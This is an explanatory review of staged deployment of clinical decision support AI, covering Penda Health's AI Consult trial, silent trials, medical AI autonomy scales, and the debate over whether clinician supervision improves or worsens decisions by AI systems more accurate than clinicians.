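# Staged Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Decision Support

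## Clinical decision support and the stages of its deployment

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. It dates from at least the 1970s, when the program MYCIN advised on infections using rules that experts had written by hand. Newer systems learn from data. Some read scans or heart traces, and others use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can comment on almost anything in a clinician's free-text note. The strongest of them now outscore doctors on many tests of diagnostic skill, and a few medical AI systems already act without a doctor's approval. One way to move from advice to action is staged deployment, which gives an AI system more authority in steps, each conditional on results from the step before.

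### One visit, from notes to decision

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a year of supervised work. Since January 2025, the clinics' electronic record has included the current version of a tool called AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool in detail.

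When the clinician enters the patient's complaint and vital signs and moves to the next field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and some examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The same check runs after the clinical notes, the test orders, the diagnosis and the prescription.

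In one visit that Korom and colleagues illustrate, the clinician prescribed an antibiotic the patient did not need, then removed it after a red alert appeared. The clinician could also have acknowledged the alert and kept the antibiotic, because AI Consult cannot change a prescription. Alerts can also lead to more care. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after AI Consult's check. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

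Some clinical software only advises, and nothing happens until a clinician acts. Other software announces a change and makes it unless a clinician cancels it. Still other software acts alone. In a closed-loop insulin system, for example, a sensor reads the patient's glucose and an algorithm adjusts the pump without anyone approving each adjustment. Software is autonomous when the AI's decision takes effect without a clinician approving it first. Software that acts unless stopped is therefore autonomous too, since its changes go ahead whether the clinician agrees with them or has not seen them.

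### The usual steps

| Step | What the AI does | Who can stop an error | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Answers old cases with known outcomes | No patient is at risk | Accuracy on stored data |
| Silent trial | Runs on live cases, with its output hidden from those giving care | No error can reach care through the AI | Accuracy on current patients; whether inputs arrive on time and in usable form |
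| Supervised stage | Advises, or proposes decisions that need approval | The clinician, before the decision takes effect | What clinicians do with the output; whether care and outcomes change |
| Retrospective review of every case | Decides; a clinician checks each case afterward | The reviewer, but only after the decision has taken effect | How the AI's decisions fare with no clinician filtering them first |
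| Review of a sample | Decides; a clinician checks some cases | The reviewer, for sampled cases only | Whether performance holds over time and larger numbers |
| Autonomous operation without routine review | Decides, and hands some cases to a human | The AI's own hand-over rule, or a patient, pharmacist or later clinician who notices | Rare errors and slow decline, if someone collects the outcomes |

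Strictly, autonomous operation begins at the fourth row, where decisions first take effect without approval. Published sequences often end before that row. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes six stages that start with past records, continue through a silent trial and a randomized trial, and end with surveillance, with a clinician prescribing throughout. The later rows matter for systems meant to act without approval, such as those in Utah's prescribing pilots, whose three phases move from approval of each prescription to review of a sample.

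Clinical AI models that score well on past records often perform worse in new settings. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of externally validated models kept their original performance. Testing a model on another hospital's records can reveal some of this decline. A silent trial, which runs the model on live data without showing clinicians its output, reveals more because stored records have usually been cleaned, while live data has not.

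*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a deep-learning model that read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which children would need surgery for a blockage. On past records its AUC was 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.) In a silent trial from August to December 2020, when no child's care depended on the model, the AUC fell to 0.50, and at its working threshold the model marked every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected a difference in the new patients, who were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but correcting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format, since the training images were JPEG files and the live ones were PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUC back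 to about 0.85, and after retraining the model reached 0.91 or better in a second silent trial.

Silent trials vary a good deal in what they check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer compared the AI's output with what on-site clinicians established about the patient. As *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, even a thorough silent trial cannot show whether the tool saves time, because clinicians do not see its output.

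A supervised stage tests how people respond to the AI within a joint workflow, a fixed arrangement of who sees the case first, who sees whose answer, and who decides. The hope is for complementarity, where the clinician and AI together do better than either does alone. Their joint performance depends heavily on overrides, in which the clinician rejects or changes the AI's recommendation. An override helps when the AI was wrong and does harm when it was right. Clinicians may also show automation bias, accepting the AI's wrong advice or missing what it missed because they rely on it, or anchoring, a pull toward the first answer they see. With regular use, clinicians may lose some of their unaided ability, which is called deskilling. They may or may not develop warranted trust, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand.

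Much about a tool like AI Consult can't be observed until clinicians see its output, including whether they follow its advice and whether patients benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which still ran on GPT-4o, between April and July 2025. An expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 284 cases. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI group's favor, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

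Newer models have superseded GPT-4o. A better model would presumably raise fewer bad alerts and catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but it would not by itself make clinicians act on good alerts. In this trial, the good alerts that clinicians did not fully follow far outnumbered the bad alerts.

Once the AI's decisions take effect without prior approval, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of reviewed AI decisions that the reviewing clinician accepts. A small review can make a system look safer than it is. Before the trial, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe output in the 99 it could assess. The true rate of unsafe output could still have been as high as about 3%. In the later trial, the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two figures are not directly comparable,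 because the version had changed and the panel looked only at red alerts.

Autonomous operation also needs rules for the cases the AI should not decide. In escalation, the AI hands a case to a human instead of deciding it. In delegation, a stated rule assigns some cases to the AI alone and the rest to clinicians. Someone also has to notice when the AI's performance declines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of models after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire them in routine practice.

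### Scales that disagree

Several groups have published scales of medical AI autonomy, and the same system can land in very different places on them.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes. Assistive software presents relevant data without a score or conclusion. Augmentative software computes a score or index. Autonomous software reaches an interpretation with no clinician involved while it runs. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a clinician decides whether to carry out the recommendation. At Level II, the clinician must have a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment or other management itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens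 AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that 43 billing codes carry one of these labels.

In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a different scale for AI agents in medical imaging. A Level 1 agent assists a clinician, who confirms every decision. A Level 2 agent plans the work and uses other software, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A Level 3 agent runs the whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, with minimal oversight. They judge that no current system fully reaches Level 3.

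AI Consult interprets the record and recommends an action without involving a clinician in the computation. Under a literal reading of the AMA's wording, it is autonomous, Level I. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, it is assisted or at most cooperative, which fits better because the tool cannot remove an antibiotic.

The scales also differ on where to place IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it to give an assessment without a specialist's supervision. Lo, in *Is AI paving the way to doctorless diagnosis*, treats the clearance as a turning point. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR at full automation, the top of a scale modeled on self-driving cars. It falls short of the top level on the scale by Zhu and colleagues, which no system has fully reached.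 Under the AMA's wording it seems to belong at Level I, the lowest autonomous level, because it delivers a finding and leaves treatment to others.

Each scale measures something different. The AMA's levels depend on what happens after the output, Zhu and colleagues' levels on how much of the workflow the software covers, and the automotive scale on whether a human has to take part in the task. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends replacing the single label with separate reports of what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it.

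### Accuracy, authority and harm

Accuracy is how often a system is right on a stated kind of case. Authority is what it may do without a clinician's approval. Harm is what an error does to the patient. People often treat these as one thing, and a rough formula keeps them apart:

expected harm per case = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it × severity of the harm

Accuracy determines the first term and authority largely determines the second, though the Kenyan trial showed that a clinician with the power to decide may still decide badly. The third depends on the task and the patient. Suppose one AI books follow-up visits and gets 5 in 100 wrong, while another starts heart drugs and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The booking system is less accurate but may still be safer to run unsupervised.

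*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* assigns authority roughly as follows: software may flag a missing appointment automatically, a clinician must confirm a suggested kidney test, and diagnosis and drug changes stay under human control. A task's risk can depend on the patient. Booking a visit is usually low risk, but it is riskier for someone with recent low blood pressure and worsening kidney results. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* gives decision support its own risk tier because wrong advice can hurt a patient even when a clinician approves it.

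Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, observe that a system with acceptable average quality is still dangerous if its worst errors occur in high-risk cases. They conclude that an AI system's authority should depend on evidence from review, not just a good accuracy score.

### Where registered trials stand

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) gives the broadest count of medical AI studies by stage of deployment. It covers 8,532 AI-related studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, through April 2026. Of these, 3,259 (38%) tested AI on past records, 1,802 (21%) were silent trials, and 3,368 (39%) gave advice to clinicians or patients and measured the effect. The remaining studies, about 100, were in the two most advanced stages, routine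 deployment and semi-autonomous operation.

It is unclear how many trials have reached semi-autonomous operation. Rokach's stage labels put only 6 trials in that category, but a separate autonomy scale in the same analysis counts 184 in which the AI adjusts treatment without approval of each change. Rokach attributes the difference to inconsistent labeling and prefers the larger figure. Of those 184 trials, 125 concern glucose control, where a sensor quickly shows whether the last dose worked. The autonomy scale is also odd, because its "advisory" level includes some systems whose output triggers action without mandatory review.

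The stage counts are uncertain because an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, assigned the stages from registry descriptions. The silent-trial count is also 24 times the number that Tikhomirov and colleagues found in the published literature. Many silent trials may go unpublished, or Claude may have counted observational studies that were never meant as a step toward deployment. Rokach's stages don't include a separate step for review after the fact, so the registry count cannot show how many systems have gone through one.

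Products on the market have not necessarily completed these steps either. Of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025, 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial and three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

Supervision is easy to justify when a system is less accurate than the clinicians overseeing it, because they will correct more of its answers than they spoil. It is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. Suppose an AI has passed its test on past records and its silent trial, and has made fewer errors than clinicians on live cases from the clinic where it will work. If clinicians must still approve its answers, some of their overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones. What reason remains, then, for a supervised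 stage?

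## The arguments for and against a supervised stage

Defenders of a supervised stage can accept that the AI is the more accurate party and still give reasons to start under supervision. Their case has five premises:

1. Test scores do not settle how a system will perform in a given clinic.
2. Clinicians who review the AI's decisions before they take effect catch some of its errors.
3. Clinicians learn from the AI during the stage, and its developers learn from the clinicians.
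4. Experience with the system earns warranted trust.
5. Together these gains exceed the cost of waiting for autonomous operation.

If all five premises are true, an AI system should work under supervision before it acts alone. Each premise is an empirical claim, and the last also requires a value judgment, because the patients who wait are often not the ones who benefit.

| Premise | What would refute it |
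|---|---|
| Test scores do not settle local performance | Scores on past records that reliably predict results in new clinics |
| Clinicians catch errors | Trials in which the AI's errors reach patients just as often with a clinician's approval as without it |
| Knowledge passes both ways | Clinicians who are no better for having worked with the AI, and later versions no better for their corrections |
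| The stage earns warranted trust | Clinicians who, after months of use, follow wrong advice as readily as right advice |
| The gains exceed the cost of waiting | Measured harm from delay that outweighs the errors prevented and the faults found |

The claim about test scores has good support. The kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested did well on past records but failed on live cases. A silent trial exposed that failure without a clinician approving anything, so the example supports testing in the clinic but not yet supervision. Silent trials suit software that reads scans, but not an AI that questions patients, because its questions immediately affect their care.

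The claim that clinicians catch some errors is almost certainly true, and it is too weak for the job. Clinicians also spoil some right answers. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and clinicians correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *s* of its right answers, supervision reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose clinicians correct half of an AI's errors but change 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, clinicians fix 500 and add 180, so their review reduces the total number of errors. If the AI makes only 100 errors, they fix 50 and add 198, so their review increases the total. But some errors matter more than others, and review that prevents one fatal overdose may be worthwhile even if it adds several minor errors.

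### The case that supervision lowers quality

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, makes the same point in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*: the better the AI gets, the likelier it is that a doctor's correction is itself the mistake. With Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, Emanuel had just published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA (August 2026). Going by the accounts in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), their argument runs like this:

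1. AI alone already matches or beats physicians on five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. Its lead will grow, because models improve faster than physicians do, and physicians may lose skill as they come to rely on AI.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human who can overrule it makes the results worse.
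4. What holds in test cases will hold for patients.

They conclude that AI alone will probably give better care on these tasks than physicians working with AI, and that it could be ready for some workflows by 2030. They rely on the last premise more than they defend it, and they list the shortage of live evidence among their caveats.

These premises are also empirical. A live trial in which clinicians beat a current model would be evidence against the claim that AI is ahead, and the forecast that its lead will grow would be weaker if physicians kept pace with new models. The claim about overruling would fail if teams regularly outperformed an AI that was already better than their clinicians. And if the AI lost its advantage when it had to gather information from patients itself, test cases would be a poor guide to its performance in practice.

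The table gives the main evidence for each task, as *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Medical Economics and Physicians Practice, 2026) reports it. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text.

| Task | System and year | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | AMIE (2025) | Questioning about the complaint rated favorably in 97% of cases, against 50% for physicians | 159 simulated consultations |
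| Diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 (2025) | Right diagnosis ranked first in 60% of cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists | 377 complex cases, of which the internists answered 302 |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (2025) | Right about four times as often as physicians, at $2,396 a case against $2,963 | 56 difficult cases |
| Recommending treatment | Cedars-Sinai's system (2025) | Optimal in 77.1% of cases, against 67.1% for physicians | 461 real visits |
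| Chronic disease | A voice-based AI that adjusts insulin (2023) | Best dose reached in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 | Randomized trial in type 2 diabetes |

Only the last two rows involve live patients. In the Microsoft study, the physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use for a difficult case. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that capability is advancing fast across this literature, but that most studies use vignettes (short written cases) and do not establish safety in real care. In a newer study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. Epocrates' summary of that study, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), still advises using such models for second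 opinions until prospective trials are complete.

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim about overruling on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments, in which adding a human helped only when the human was better at the task than the AI. They also cite a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. Their explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts.

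All these language models have been succeeded by newer ones, which have probably widened their lead on written cases. The age of the studies is therefore a weak argument for physician review. However, a wider lead would not show whether written cases resemble real patients.

One paper is inconsistent about the age of AI systems. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but the human-AI teams in its own meta-analysis must have used old systems as well. The people in such teams also had little practice with AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies where AI alone beat AI-aided humans had never used advanced generative AI. Training might reduce the performance lost by adding a human, but those studies don't show by how much.

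Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology. AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, so they think collaboration works best. The exception follows from their rule, which applies task by task. Even within radiology, Europe has certified one product, ChestLink, to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Two of the four authors stand to profit if regulators accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm with health care holdings. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the central claim plausible, answers that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to examine closely which studies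 the authors kept and which they set aside, but they do not make the arithmetic of overrides wrong.

### What the critics dispute

Few of the published replies deny that AI does well on test cases. The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors "given a curated set of facts", and that doctors may get in its way. He objects that patients usually do not know which facts matter, so someone has to draw them out. The evidence is a 2026 Oxford study of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Laypeople who consulted the models about a case did much worse than the models did when given the written case directly.

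*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were not ill. They were relaying someone else's symptoms, and in one example a participant described "the worst headache" of a person's life to the AI as a bad headache. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people with real headaches also leave things out, and AMIE's high scores for taking histories came from consultations with actors.

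Their better evidence is the 461 visits in the table, in which the AI interviewed real patients in an online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians saw the same patients with the AI's advice available, and their recommendations were still worse on average than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports that the visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI declined to advise in about a fifth of cases. The result is real, but it covers a small and easy part of medicine and measures the quality of recommendations, not what happened to the patients afterward.

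A reader's comment under Prasad's post offers a different explanation of why doctors add so little in these trials. Someone has already assembled, checked and corrected the written case, so the physician has no errors left to fix. In a clinic, the record may be wrong, and the physician may be the only person checking it. If this explanation is correct, the trials remove the errors that clinicians are good at catching. The comment cites a study of 2,400 real patients by Hager and colleagues (2024), in which models' performance fell sharply once they had to request the information themselves. Those models were built on Llama 2 and are several generations old, so someone would need to repeat the test on current systems before it counted as evidence against them.

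Clinicians may also notice things that never enter the record. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in neurological intensive care, recalls feeling that something was wrong with patients whose scans and scores were stable. She acted on that instinct and believes the outcome would otherwise have been different. Recollections like these leave out the occasions when instinct raised a false alarm. Even so, a clinician who is less accurate than an AI can improve on its results by using information it lacks.

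Bagci (2026), in *Beyond autonomy*, argues that an AI that succeeds at separate tasks may not succeed when they are combined. Bagci cites a 2025 Stanford experiment in which a system built from the best AI agent for each subtask diagnosed less accurately than one built from weaker agents that worked together better. If so, winning on five tasks tested one at a time would not show that the AI can manage a whole visit.

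Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, objects to what the studies measure. His example in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* is the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, where documentation improved but treatment failure did not measurably fall. Emanuel could cite the same trial for his side, because it tested an AI that advised clinicians rather than one that acted, and the clinicians often did not fully follow its good alerts.

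### Where the professional bodies stand

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internists, holds that AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians". The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for the same reason. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that physicians "have to be in the loop". Whyte has conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but maintains that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". In summer 2026, the AMA's delegates called for regulations requiring any use of AI in health care to be physician-led, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

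Taken at face value, these positions do not support a supervised *stage*, because a stage ends when the evidence is good enough and a rule that physicians always decide has no end. Some of the reasons for the rule do not depend on how accurate AI is. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 article in which Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but still want a human to accept the risk of treatment and answer for the outcome. Practicing doctors seem to agree. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, in which 99% wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none would let AI manage routine decisions alone. The survey measured doctors' preferences, which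 may differ from what is good for patients.

The AMA has since taken a position that fits staged deployment better. In its October 2026 framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, the AMA says that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (discussed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). That principle is hard to reconcile with a permanent physician veto, unless the authority an AI can earn never includes the final decision.

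A rival proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its model state law would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that treats patients with no human supervising each case. A company would hold a provisional license for a two-year trial period, during which no clinician would have to approve anything. It would receive a full license once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional license on the basis of its own sworn statement.

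### Correcting decisions and measuring the system

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "supervision" to mean two things. A supervisor can correct individual decisions, which benefits the current patient. A supervisor can also measure the system's performance to learn whether it should have more authority, less or none, which mostly benefits later patients. The evidence from Emanuel and colleagues that doctors make an AI's answers worse is about correction, and it does not establish how good the AI is in a particular clinic.

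The two sides are closer on measurement than they sound. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes on medical AI, calls the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel tells Southwick that AI does need testing in real clinics, and blames the shortage of such tests on unsettled rules for regulation, liability and payment. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a separate article by Khosla and a co-author, calls for experiments that put AI in control. An AI needs some authority to collect live evidence but should not have much until that evidence exists, and a limited stage is one way to meet both conditions.

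A supervised stage can be justified even if it makes each decision slightly worse, because it can reveal faults in the system. Suppose supervision adds one serious error per 1,000 decisions, so a stage covering 5,000 decisions adds five. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the system has a hidden fault, which the stage would reveal and which would otherwise cause 200 serious errors. The stage then prevents 20 serious errors on average. If it continued to 50,000 decisions without revealing anything more, it would add 50 errors and still prevent only 20. Supervision is worth continuing for as long as clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. When they introduce more than they correct, it is justified only while there is more to learn about the system.

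A supervised stage meant to measure the AI's performance needs to be designed as an experiment, with a stated question, a set number of cases, a result that would widen the AI's authority and a result that would end the trial. Clinicians should record their own decision before they see the AI's, since an approval given afterward partly reflects anchoring on the AI's answer. Someone also has to find out what happened to the patients. The clinician's veto can be narrower than usual. If clinicians block only decisions that look dangerous and log their other disagreements, they overrule fewer correct decisions without losing any information.

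### A fault in one small group

A hypothetical AI makes a yes-or-no treatment decision for 10,000 patients a year. Doctors would get 10% of these decisions wrong, whoever the patient was. The AI gets 40% wrong among 100 patients with an uncommon condition and 4% wrong among the rest. It makes 436 errors a year, while doctors would make 1,000, so it would pass the Cicero Institute's test if the state looked only at overall performance. But patients with the uncommon condition are four times as likely to get a wrong decision from the AI as from a doctor.

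Suppose 50 clinicians between them approve every decision. Each one meets about two of these patients a year and sees, on average, less than one AI mistake among them. Clinicians will correct some of those mistakes, which matters a great deal to the patients affected. But nobody will see a pattern unless somebody collects the overrides and sorts them by condition. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may also accept its mistakes, leaving no override to collect.

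Retrospective review of a random sample does little better. A sample of 300 decisions would include about three patients from the group, with a 30% chance of including none of the AI's errors on those patients. The reviewers would report accuracy of around 96% and probably recommend expansion.

The fault starts to show if clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer. If clinicians and the AI make mistakes independently, they would disagree in about 42% of the small group's cases and 13% of everyone else's. The higher rate would be a reason to review the small group's cases, though disagreement alone does not show whether the clinician or the AI was right.

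Reviewing a set number of patients from every group works best. In 30 patients with the uncommon condition, reviewers would find about 12 errors, compared with one at the AI's usual error rate. This requires someone to have thought of the condition beforehand, or to have outcomes for all patients and search them for clusters. It also takes about 3,000 decisions to reach 30 such patients. The length of a measuring stage therefore depends on the smallest group it is meant to protect, and a fixed period of some months may be too short for a quiet clinic and needlessly long for a busy one. Once reviewers have found the fault, clinicians can take over decisions for that group while the AI continues with the rest.

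### Whether clinicians can supervise at all

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to write extra documentation and reassure the patient, and they face liability for a late diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this recommendation relies on the fragile assumption that people already at the limits of their time and attention can also detect the errors of a system whose workings they cannot see.

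According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Price expects part of the problem to ease as medical schools teach more about AI. Automation bias and heavy workloads will remain, and workloads are heaviest in the places with the least money. Those places also have the most to gain from a system that needs fewer doctors.

The objection is strong against supervision meant to correct the AI's mistakes. It applies much less to supervision meant to measure the AI's accuracy, because that work does not have to happen during the visit or be done by the treating clinician. A hospital can pay a few reviewers to examine a chosen sample of cases with ample time and access to later results. If a biopsy or follow-up shows whether the nodule was cancer, the reviewers do not need to understand how the AI reached its answer. But a review done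 months later cannot help a patient who has already had the biopsy, so a hospital that relies on such reviews should not also tell patients that a doctor is catching the AI's mistakes.

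## Whether a clinician with AI decides better than the AI alone

People generally do better with an AI's help than without it. But when the AI is already more accurate than the clinician, the case for a supervised stage depends on whether the two together do better than the AI alone. In experiments that measured this, they did not do better on average, although few of these experiments resemble a clinic.

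When the AI alone decides better than the clinician alone, a team that outperforms the AI also outperforms the clinician, so complementarity depends only on comparing the team with the AI.

### When overrides raise accuracy

Suppose the AI answers every case and a clinician either accepts the answer or overrides it. Four quantities determine how often the final answer is right:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
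- *u* is the share of its right answers that the clinician wrongly overturns.
- *v* is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician overturns.
- *r* is the share of those overrides of wrong answers that reach the right answer.

The final answer is right if the AI was right and the clinician left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the clinician replaced its answer with the right one:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*vr*

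Subtracting *a* shows that the team beats the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*vr* > *au*

This is the earlier condition for review to reduce errors, but it now includes *r* because a doctor who spots an error may not correct it. For example, a doctor may rightly doubt an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but settle on heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung. For a yes-or-no question, *r* is 1 because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

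In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI gets 900 right. The clinician overturns 40 of its 100 wrong answers and reaches the right answer in 28 (70%) of those cases, but also overturns 45 (5%) of its 900 right answers. Together they get 883 cases right, or 88.3%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. To at least match the AI alone, the clinician could overturn no more than 28 right answers, or about 3.1% of them.

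If the AI's accuracy rises to 98% and the clinician still fixes the same share of its errors, the clinician can overturn only about 0.6% of the AI's right answers before doing worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes only 20 errors, and the clinician fixes five or six of them. A clinician who still overturned 5% of the right answers would lower accuracy from 98% to 93.7%.

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 cases | Most right answers the clinician can overturn without a net loss | How many times likelier an override must be when the AI is wrong |
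|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 7.0% | 6 |
| 90% | 28 | 3.1% | 13 |
| 95% | 14 | 1.5% | 27 |
| 98% | 5.6 | 0.6% | 70 |

The more accurate the AI, the more selective a clinician's overrides must be. The last column comes from rearranging the condition to *v*/*u* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*r*). To meet it as the AI improves, the clinician has to get better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. Overriding less often is not enough, because dropping half of the overrides at random halves both the errors fixed and the right answers spoiled, which leaves *v*/*u* unchanged.

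The table holds the clinician's skill constant, which may not be realistic. The errors that remain in a very accurate AI could be ones that clinicians would also miss, and then *v* would fall. They could also come from facts the clinician knows and the AI does not, and then *v* might stay high. Few trials report *u* and *v*. Most give only overall scores for clinicians, AI and the two together, which show whether overrides helped but not how.

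### Averages across many experiments

Emanuel and colleagues rely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The meta-analysis reports results in Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be pooled. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

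When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and participant pool on different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

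The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from what people did with its answers. On the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made per 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

Most of these experiments were not medical, and participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. Results varied widely between experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. However, in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most supervised stages.

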